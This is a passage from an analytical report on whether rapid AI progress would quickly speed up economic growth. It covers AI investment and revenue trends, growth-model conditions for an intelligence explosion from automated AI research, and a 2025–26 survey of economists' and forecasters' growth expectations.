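If spending kept growing at the same rate, it would exceed total US output in 2034 and total world output in 2036. Spending growth has to slow well before then unless output grows faster.

Keeping growth gradual would become difficult earlier, because building data centres itself counts as output. In the table, spending rises by $3.2 trillion between 2029 and 2030. If other spending didn't fall, that increase alone would add more than 2 percentage points to world growth. For growth to stay normal, people would have to build fewer houses and factories, or consume less.

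If spending grew by 30% a year instead, it would take about ten years to reach 5% of world output. A forecaster who assumes that AI budgets grow more slowly can therefore treat the pace of AI progress as separate from the pace of economy-wide change for longer, but would then have to explain how AI keeps improving at its current pace.

The companies are already running short of their own money. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026), a Turkish summary of their accounts, they invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and their operations brought in $498 billion in cash. Investment had risen by 93% in a year and cash from operations by 24%. If both kept growing at those rates, investment in the first nine months of 2027 would exceed cash from operations by about $340 billion.

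Lenders can cover such a gap for a while. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies will invest $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they can pay for from their own cash. Investment would then be growing slightly more slowly than in the table.

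So far, the wider economy has paid for AI mainly through advertising, online shopping and cloud computing. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that some of these businesses are now slowing, partly because of AI. Google's AI answers, for example, are popular but have made its search engine less profitable. Cloud sales are growing much faster, by 48% in a year at Microsoft's Azure and by more than 100% at Google. Alphabet still lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in one day in late October.

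A fall in share prices could slow AI spending years before that spending reached any limit set by world output. Investors will pay for AI in advance as long as they expect large profits later. If they lose confidence, AI companies will have to rely on current revenue. Physical shortages can also slow spending. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, which is a small example of the adjustment costs in GATE.

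### Revenue and AI's abilities

AI developers' revenue is much smaller than this investment. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion.

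In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, estimated that AI revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has recently been rising by about 15 points a year. The table starts from revenue of $135 billion in late 2026 and compares tenfold yearly growth with 3.4-fold growth, which is roughly how fast OpenAI's revenue has grown.

| Late in the year | Revenue, growing tenfold | Share of world output | Revenue, growing 3.4-fold | Share of world output |
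|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.35 trillion | 1% | $0.46 trillion | 0.4% |
| 2028 | $13.5 trillion | 10% | $1.6 trillion | 1% |
| 2029 | $135 trillion | 97% | $5.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2030 | $1,350 trillion | 925% | $18 trillion | 12% |

World output in this table grows at its usual pace, so the tenfold column becomes absurd by 2029. Either revenue stops rising tenfold for every 15-point gain in the index, the index rises more slowly, or the economy grows much faster.

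Economic change would stop being gradual even earlier. Revenue of $13.5 trillion in 2028 would be more than a quarter of what all the world's workers earn. Some of it could be money that firms used to spend on wages, and a firm that pays for AI instead of an employee may produce no more than before. GDP could then look fairly normal while wages and jobs changed enormously. At OpenAI's slower rate, revenue would reach a similar size about two years later.

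The ratio is probably the easiest of these to give up. It compares two quantities that have risen quickly over the same few years, and revenue also depends on prices and on how many people have started using AI. Competition could make AI so cheap that people use far more of it without paying much more. Many new abilities may also be worth little until firms reorganise around them.

A forecaster who expects the index to keep rising by 15 points a year, but AI revenue to stay below 2% of world output in 2030, must also expect the ratio to weaken a great deal. Revenue could rise only about 22-fold while the index rose by 60 points, which is tenfold for every 45 points. That forecast is possible, and figures for 2027 should already give some idea of whether it is right. If the index rises by 15 points that year, this forecast implies that revenue will slightly more than double, whereas at the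 August ratio it would rise tenfold.

### Progress without more spending

Better algorithms could let AI keep improving after spending levels off. The studies that Epoch cites in *GATE* find that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Davidson cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. If both trends continued and spending on the largest training run stayed constant, effective compute would rise 10,000-fold in about 8 to 12 years. If that spending instead rose by 78% a year, like the four companies' investment, the same increase would take about 5 to 7 years. Growth in spending would then account for less than half of the progress.

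Algorithms probably won't keep improving that quickly on a constant research budget, though. In the Full Takeoff Model, each doubling of the total research done on algorithms makes them about 2.4 times better. Making them 1,000 times better would take eight doublings, or 256 times the research done so far. If this year's research equals a fifth of all earlier research, then at a constant budget the next doubling takes five years, the one after that takes ten, and the third takes twenty. Past progress in algorithms came while companies were hiring more researchers and buying more chips for experiments, so it is only partly independent of spending.

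AI companies could also put more of their existing chips into a single training run. Davidson thought that by 2030 there might still be room to increase the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest run by 10 to 100 times. A company that did this could make a much better AI system without increasing the world's total spending on chips. It would have to take the chips away from paying customers or other research, and it could do so only once. But a hundredfold increase would cover two of the four factors of ten in the 10,000-fold gap, and Davidson finds that such increases are central to the simulations where takeoff lasts less than a year.

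Algorithms could more permanently break the link between AI progress and spending if AI did most of the research on them. The same budget would then pay for more research every year as the AI got better, even if nobody outside the company paid to use it. GATE excludes this possibility, but the Full Takeoff Model includes it.

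## Whether automated AI research would speed up everything else

If automated research lets AI progress accelerate on a fixed budget, economic output might accelerate soon afterwards, much later or hardly at all. Davidson and colleagues built their growth model to work out how much automation would make growth explode. One of its four sectors produces goods and services, and the other three do research on AI software, computer hardware and all other technology.

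AI can work in all four sectors. In simplified form, the amount of work it can do is

AI labour = quality of software × quality of hardware × spending on chips

The technological feedback loop runs through the quality of software and hardware, and the economic feedback loop runs through spending on chips.

### The condition for explosive growth

Growth explodes in the model if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

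Each f is the share of people's tasks that AI has taken over in a sector: output (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A). Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in that kind of research. Labour's share of income, 1 − α, is about 0.6.

Suppose AI labour grows by 10% a year and AI does half of all software research. Research effort on software then grows by about 5% a year. If β_S is 1, that is enough to keep software improving by 5% a year, which adds 5 percentage points to the growth of AI labour. The left-hand side of the condition is the sum of these contributions from all four sectors for each 1% of growth in AI labour. If the sum is more than 1, growth in AI labour more than sustains itself.

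Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general technology. After a doubling in quality, the same research effort produces 87% as much growth as before in hardware, 50% in software and 12% in general technology. Hardware therefore has by far the largest effect on the total, and a modest amount of automation there is enough.

| What AI automates | Share of tasks at which the total reaches 1 |
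|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100% |

Growth explodes only above these shares, so with β_S at 1, even full automation of software research isn't quite enough by itself. The other thresholds aren't comparable to Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023, because f here counts only the work that people would otherwise do.

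The thresholds also depend heavily on the low β for hardware. If β_H were 0.5, AI would have to automate either half of hardware research, instead of a fifth, or 22% of tasks in every sector. The estimates for software are uncertain too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several studies of how much software improves for each doubling of research. Their central estimates correspond to a β_S from about 0.5 for language models to 1.2 for computer chess. Automating a little over half of software research would be enough by itself at the low end of that range, but even full automation would fall short at the high end.

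### How soon growth would explode

The condition determines whether growth explodes, but not when. Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, and software quality initially triples every year. In the equations, quality becomes infinite after slightly less than two years if β_S is 0.5, about nine years if it is 0.9, and about 90 years if it is 0.99. All three values satisfy the condition.

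Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. The terms in the condition add up to about 1.33, with 1 from software, 0.25 from hardware, and about 0.08 from output and general research together.

The small contributions matter because software is exactly on the threshold, with β_S at 1. Software therefore improves at a steady rate on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the computing power doubles that rate. The software loop needs better chips, or more of them, to keep accelerating, and in the simulation the 5% automation elsewhere helps supply them.

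In this scenario, software would improve much faster than output would grow. When AI does 5% of the work in production, multiplying AI labour by 1,000 directly raises output by only 41%, even after firms add buildings and equipment to match. Raising world growth from 3% a year to the 19% needed for a four-year doubling would require AI labour to grow about 18-fold a year. Doubling output in one year would require AI labour to grow almost 600,000-fold in that year. Actual output would probably fall further behind, because the calculation leaves out adoption lags. But AI could also take over more than 5% of production, which would narrow the gap.

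### How fast AI must take over the remaining tasks

The condition above assumes that there are no weak links, meaning that enough AI labour at some tasks can make up for a shortage of people at others. Tadepalli argues that this is unrealistic for AI research. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students could have replaced him. Many copies of a mediocre AI system might not have been able to replace him either.

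Davidson and colleagues also consider weak links and find that they don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli works out how fast that is for AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If AI could do a share f of the tasks in unlimited quantities and people moved to the rest, the most research they could do together would be

research ceiling = research by people alone × (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

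With σ at 0.5, raising f from 50% to 75% halves the share of tasks left to people and quadruples the ceiling. Research keeps accelerating only if the ceiling rises faster than new ideas get harder to find. In practice, people's share of tasks must shrink faster than 1 − σ times the historical growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli estimates this growth rate from the number of staff at AI companies, which has risen about 2.4-fold a year. People's share of research tasks would then have to fall by 28% a year if σ is 0.61, as in GATE, or by 45% a year if σ is 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti.

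Nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the actual rate from AI's time horizon on tasks that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has timed people doing. He assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length, its time horizon, and none longer. In METR's data, longer tasks are rarer, to the extent that each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. On these figures, better software alone cuts people's share by almost 70% a year, well above the required rate for either value of σ.

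The estimate depends heavily on METR's tasks being like real research. A quick task can still be hard if it requires good judgement about which experiment to run. METR's tasks are also fairly short, so Tadepalli has to assume the pattern continues for projects lasting months.

The wider economy is much further from such speeds. Jones and Tonetti's historical rate for it is only 1.7% a year. AI research could overcome its weak links years before factories, hospitals and building sites overcome theirs.

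### Whether AI becomes efficient enough

Tadepalli finds that an intelligence explosion also requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do. If AI learns to do every research task but each copy needs as much computing power as before, the same chips must be divided among more tasks. The number of AI researchers doesn't grow, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

He compares growth in AI efficiency with growth in research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than staff numbers. Each doubling of total research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything above 2 is enough for progress to accelerate.

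That margin is much too small to settle the question, because the estimates he draws on for how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. Both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that used different values for the uncertain quantities. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but didn't become efficient fast enough. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

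An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of one, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence and his model leaves out some important obstacles. The result is more useful for deciding what to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

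### Computing power for experiments

One of those obstacles is the computing power needed to test ideas. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released system. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by 100 but the company had the same chips, each researcher could run only a hundredth as many experiments.

AI researchers might get around this by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. But some ideas that work in small AI systems fail in large ones. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If training runs and useful experiments both become ten times larger, the same chips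 can run only a tenth as many experiments.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace experiments with research labour, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Tadepalli reports that the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

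A shortage of chips could also prevent AI from benefiting from better algorithms after researchers have found them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many recent improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version, AI's ability is

ability = training compute × the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute

With 10 units of training compute, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles AI's ability from 50 to 100, but improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If real algorithms behave at all like this, automated research would soon need more computing power, and AI progress would again depend on money from investors or the wider economy.

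### The length of each round

AI improves in rounds. Researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help them find the next improvement. The models so far leave out this delay because they treat AI progress as continuous, so each improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it changes what kind of growth is possible.

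For growth to become infinite by a particular date, AI has to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement before then. This can happen only if the rounds shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the AI now runs twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

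If every round takes at least three months, growth can be far faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, however much AI improves in each round. Suppose each round takes exactly three months, and the first doubles AI's abilities, the second quadruples them, the third multiplies them by eight, and so on. AI's abilities then rise about 1,000-fold in the first year and 67 million-fold in the second.

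Ord's argument therefore applies to the six-year date in Davidson and colleagues' simulation if there is any limit to how short a round can be, but it doesn't show that the acceleration before that date is wrong. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity. He thinks AI progress would more plausibly accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once they could get no shorter. It would slow down as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

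Generation times also vary greatly between kinds of research. AI can revise the software tools it works with in seconds, while improving the way a new system is trained takes months. Replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. This makes it much harder to predict the near future from the explosion condition, because hardware research contributes the most to that condition and has some of the longest generation times. Automating slightly more than 20% of hardware research might be enough for growth to explode eventually, but much of the benefit would come only after companies had designed new chips, built factories and installed equipment.

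Even for software, training a large AI system can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing system instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go.

A moderate speed-up could still separate AI progress from economic change, even if growth didn't explode or keep accelerating. Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times faster and it stayed at that speed, AI would make as much progress each year as it used to make in a decade. If firms still took ten years to adopt a new system, AI would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace by the time they finished.

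### The strength of the feedback loop so far

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI now speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and with the same number of people. They multiply three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI's abilities from better algorithms

Progress accelerates if the product of the three numbers is more than 1. The calculation uses 1 for the first number, the returns to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It uses about 6.5 for the third, measured on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second number must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

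They compare this with the experience of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Claude gained 16 points on the index. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that productivity gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. If each point had raised it by 15%, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

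Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and engineers' work is only one input to research. In a separate METR survey, technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold.

But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. By some estimates, AI companies now make their algorithms ten times more efficient each year. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the returns to research rise from 1 to about 2.1. The threshold then falls to roughly 7%, which is below the engineers' 9%.

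Research inputs are probably growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI systems that write code for its staff had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough. This is the most reasonable reading of the data, but one of their estimates could easily be wrong by enough to reverse it. They also expect each point on the index to matter more as AI gets better at research, so the loop could become strong enough even if the threshold stays at 15%.

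### Research led by Claude

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development Claude can do with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time its staff spend on it, and rated how far Claude had automated it.

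A 26% share doesn't necessarily mean that research has become much faster, because the remaining 74% still limits progress. Even if Claude did its share of the work instantly and for free, and people moved to the rest, the research ceiling would rise only 1.5-fold with σ at 0.3 and 2.2-fold with σ at 0.61.

The share of work that people lead fell from 99% to 74% in five months. If it kept falling at that rate, it would halve every year, which is slightly faster than Tadepalli's model requires with σ at 0.3 and much faster than it requires with σ at 0.61. Five months is a short time, though, and Claude may have taken over the easiest work first. Some of the change probably also came from larger training runs, which wouldn't keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic used its own AI models to rate the work and hasn't published the ratings for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check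 which kinds of work people still lead.

Other evidence suggests that AI is much better at some parts of research than others. Anthropic compared how well its systems and human researchers choose the next step in AI research projects. Its 2025 systems made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. AI systems often outperform people who spend 8 to 40 hours speeding up a piece of code. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

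Such unevenness could produce a burst of progress that soon fades. Suppose training an AI system requires two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making that process free would save only another $5 million. For progress to continue, AI would have to improve the other process as well. Someone who measured the feedback loop during the first improvement could easily mistake the burst for the start of an intelligence explosion.

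### From AI research to output

An intelligence explosion might also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from those that help it produce goods and services. The feedback loop depends only on the first kind. AI could become superhuman at writing software and designing training methods while its ability to run a hotel or manage a building project improves at the old rate.

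This is plausible because AI learns fastest where it can check its own work. It can test thousands of versions of a program in a day and measure which run faster. A treatment for a chronic illness may take years to test on patients, and more computing power can't make them respond sooner. AI might therefore solve famous problems in mathematics and still add little to the output of most industries.

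Common measures of AI progress could exaggerate how much automated AI research helped the economy. Ord notes that the time horizon would become infinite if AI never failed at METR's kind of computer tasks, however long they were. The same AI might still be slow to learn unfamiliar work or unable to do things the tasks don't test.

AI companies could keep accelerating in the meantime without much help from the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic feedback loop can operate inside a single company, which spends extra revenue or investment on more chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic tripled their combined annual revenue from about $135 billion, they could buy far more computing power, but the increase in revenue would equal only about 0.2% of world output.

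The loop would still depend on people outside the companies accepting more data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. If research needs more chips, such cancellations would slow both AI progress and any effect on output. If research can advance with better software alone, they would mainly limit how many copies of the AI companies could run for customers, and AI could get further ahead of the economy.

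A narrow acceleration could also suddenly become broad. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from very few examples and keep learning on the job. Such a system could do work that has little training data, including much of the work in ordinary firms. Output would still rise only after those firms adopted the system and, for physical work, after someone built the robots.

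## What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

Growth models derive results from assumptions without showing which assumptions people actually make. To find out, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people for separate forecasts of AI progress and the US economy, and then asked how the economy would grow if AI progress turned out to be slow, moderate or rapid.

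### How the survey worked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours on average, and about 3% of the invited experts finished them. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers to correct for this.

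Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
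| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory in the world |
| Average probability, economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of its survey, adds that AI in the rapid scenario can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The researchers told forecasters that the scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Anyone who accepts the rapid scenario therefore can't explain slow growth by AI being too expensive or error-prone in 2030.

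### Fast AI and ordinary growth

The next table shows each group's median forecast of US growth. The 2030 columns show average annual growth from 2025 to 2029, and the 2050 columns show it from 2045 to 2049. "AI experts" combines company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
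| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists thought there was a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, but they expected growth to stay close to its 2.4% average for the five years to 2025. Those who thought rapid progress more likely had only slightly higher growth forecasts. This is good evidence that people distinguish the pace of AI progress from the pace of economy-wide change, though it can't show that they are right to.

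The researchers estimate that an extra percentage point of annual growth would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050. Economists were less sure about the rapid scenario. In their median forecast, annual growth in the late 2040s had a one-in-ten chance of being below 1% and a one-in-ten chance of being above 7%.

Economists expected bigger changes in employment. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% in early 2026. They expected it to fall to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario and to 59.2% in the slow one. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. It equals about 11 million people in today's population, which they round to 10 million jobs. They warn that this is only a rough measure of AI's effect, because the two scenarios may differ in other ways.

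Economists also expected the richest 10% of households to own 80% of US wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023. The share was last that high in 1939. They expected workers to receive 45% of output instead of 55%.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Forecasters may disagree about growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how a given level of capability will affect the economy. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. The lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.07 percentage points, and the highest is from Epoch AI's GATE model, at 30 points. The Penn Wharton Budget Model gives 0.15 points, Goldman Sachs 1.5, and the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh 18.

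Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, concluded that the forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about AI. The low forecasts mostly start from what AI could already do. Acemoglu, for example, assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use for 23% of those within ten years, which is less than 5% of all tasks. Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from a scenario in which AI can do everything within 20 years, even though their model has weak links too. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) also complained that most academic forecasts assume AI will not improve. If so, we can't use them to judge whether modest growth is compatible with human-level AI.

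Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their survey. Their calculation for economists has four steps:

1. Each economist gave a low, middle and high forecast of growth, both overall and in the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set.
2. They worked out a third curve for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. If an economist expects 2.5% growth overall, and 3.3% in a rapid scenario with a 14% chance, growth in the other scenarios must average about 2.4%.
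3. They pooled the curves. This is like picking a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve. The variance of the results measures how widely they are spread.
4. They divided the variance by its source.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
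| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. About 98% of the variance that comes from disagreement reflects different views on how much the economy would grow in a given scenario, rather than on how likely the scenario is.

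The last row is small partly because economists expect rapid AI progress to add little to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds 0.9 points to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only about 0.1 points. If everyone agreed that it would bring 30% growth, the same change in probability would raise expected growth by almost 4 points. Some of Cunningham's 14 forecasts are that high, but few people in the survey expected anything close to it, so both conclusions could be right about the forecasts they cover.

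The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which one will happen as disagreement about economics. A rough estimate based on economists' median growth forecasts (2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate) suggests that this miscounted disagreement accounts for only 1–2% of the variance in the 2030 forecasts.

The timing of the forecasts is a more serious problem. The 2030 growth figure covers 2025 to 2029, before AI has to reach the level the scenario describes. The 2050 figure depends on what happens to AI after 2030, which the scenario doesn't specify. One economist might assume that AI stalls in 2031 and another that it keeps improving for 20 years. The survey would record their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, although they disagree about AI.

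### The economists' reasons

The economists most often explained modest growth by slow and uneven adoption of AI, often citing electricity, cars or personal computers as examples. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. Many also pointed to an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change.

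This last group of reasons does little to explain why rapid AI progress would add only one point. An ageing population lowers growth whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

Some economists thought that very capable AI could also cause wars, unrest or a mass exit from work. The median forecast of 3.5% could therefore reflect the chances of both a boom and a disaster. Cunningham (2026) replies in *Taking AGI Literally* that these economists' pessimistic forecasts should then have been much worse for the rapid scenario than overall, but they were slightly better. For 2030, the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1.2% in the rapid scenario and below 1.0% overall.

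A more convincing explanation is that the boom might be over by 2045. One economist wrote that AI will add most to growth while firms are adopting it, and less once they have found the best uses. The survey asked about growth only in the late 2020s and the late 2040s, and the researchers drew a straight line between the two to get their figure of 25%. An economist who expected growth of 10% a year throughout the 2030s could have given the same answers.

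### What one extra point would require

Forecasting that growth will stay close to the straight line requires some strong assumptions. Cunningham argues that standard growth models predict extraordinary growth once AI can do every task a person can, and he thinks the rapid scenario comes close to that. He imagines 100 million AI workers in 2030, each equivalent to a person, with the number doubling every year. Doubling the effective workforce every year would raise output by about 59% a year if labour receives two-thirds of income and nothing else changes. Cunningham gives a rise of a third, which is too low for the model he uses. As firms added buildings and equipment to match, output would soon be doubling every year.

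Slow adoption wouldn't hold back growth for long if the economy's potential output doubled every year. Suppose only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output closed each year, a rate that would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. Output would still grow by 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 56% in the fifth, because the gap would keep widening. To keep growth at 3.5% for all five years, regulation would have to hold output 96% below its potential by the fifth year.

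Cunningham assumes AI can do everything, so his calculation has no weak links. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, but not necessarily all. If the remaining tasks limit how much AI can add in total, slow adoption is enough to produce the output the economists forecast. Suppose AI could eventually raise output by 50%, which is what Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for infinitely productive cognitive work when σ is 0.5. If the economy took 20 years to get half of that gain, output in 2050 would be 25% higher, as the economists expect.

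But the rapid scenario also includes robots that can work in any factory, which makes the forecast harder to defend. Suppose AI does the work it takes over almost for free, firms add buildings and equipment to match, and σ is 0.3. If displaced workers produced nothing, AI could take over about 40% of people's work and still raise output by only 25%. If they moved to other tasks and were just as productive there, AI could take over only about 15% before output rose by more than that.

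Economists in the survey seem closer to the second assumption. In the rapid scenario, they expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 and a participation rate about three points lower than in their overall forecast. So they must assume either that most displaced workers move to much less productive jobs, or that AI able to do most human work in 2030 has taken over only a small additional part of it by 2050. They expected people to use generative AI for 62% of working hours by 2050, but those hours include work in which AI only helps.

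The forecast is therefore coherent, but it depends on AI remaining unable to do some necessary tasks, or on firms and governments leaving much of AI's ability unused for decades. It also depends on AI doing little to speed up research. Other models, with weaker bottlenecks, give very different results. Potlogea and Ho find that in GATE's default version, growth exceeds 30% a year once AI does somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

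### A superforecaster's objections

Peter McCluskey, who criticizes Jones's scenarios similarly, took part in the survey as a superforecaster. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he describes his answers using those he gave to equivalent questions in another survey that February. He put the chance of rapid progress at 49% and expected the economy to grow by 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. That would make it about 260 times larger, whereas growth of 3.5% a year would only double it.

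For 2030, McCluskey thinks he disagrees with the others mainly about how quickly AI will spread. For later years, he doubts that anyone can separate AI's adoption from its ability. Very capable AI could start new firms and run them with few human employees, whereas economists usually think of adoption as something existing firms do. These new firms would have no old routines to change and could take customers from companies that were slow to adopt AI. They might still need permits, factories and customers' trust, so better AI wouldn't remove every delay. But a forecaster who applies electricity's adoption lag to the rapid scenario assumes that AI good enough to run a company won't change how companies adopt technology.

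McCluskey also suspects that participants relied too heavily on past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept that this is possible, because the survey displayed historical data prominently. McCluskey wonders whether the busiest AI researchers, who may have seen the largest effects of AI, were the least likely to spend eight hours on a survey. Karger and colleagues had listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, before removing duplicates, and only 30 took part. The AI experts' median of 5.3% may therefore be a poor guide to what people at the leading companies believe. This matters less for the economists, whose low forecasts fit what most of their profession has published.

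## What economic statistics show so far and what they can miss

The economists in that survey submitted their forecasts by February 2026. Since then, AI systems have kept improving quickly, while US growth has looked fairly normal apart from one strong quarter. That fits what the economists expected, but it also fits several of the views they disagree with. Some kinds of economic change would also hardly affect the figures.

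### AI progress and the US economy in late 2026

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The record may be higher by now, because Anthropic announced a newer version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

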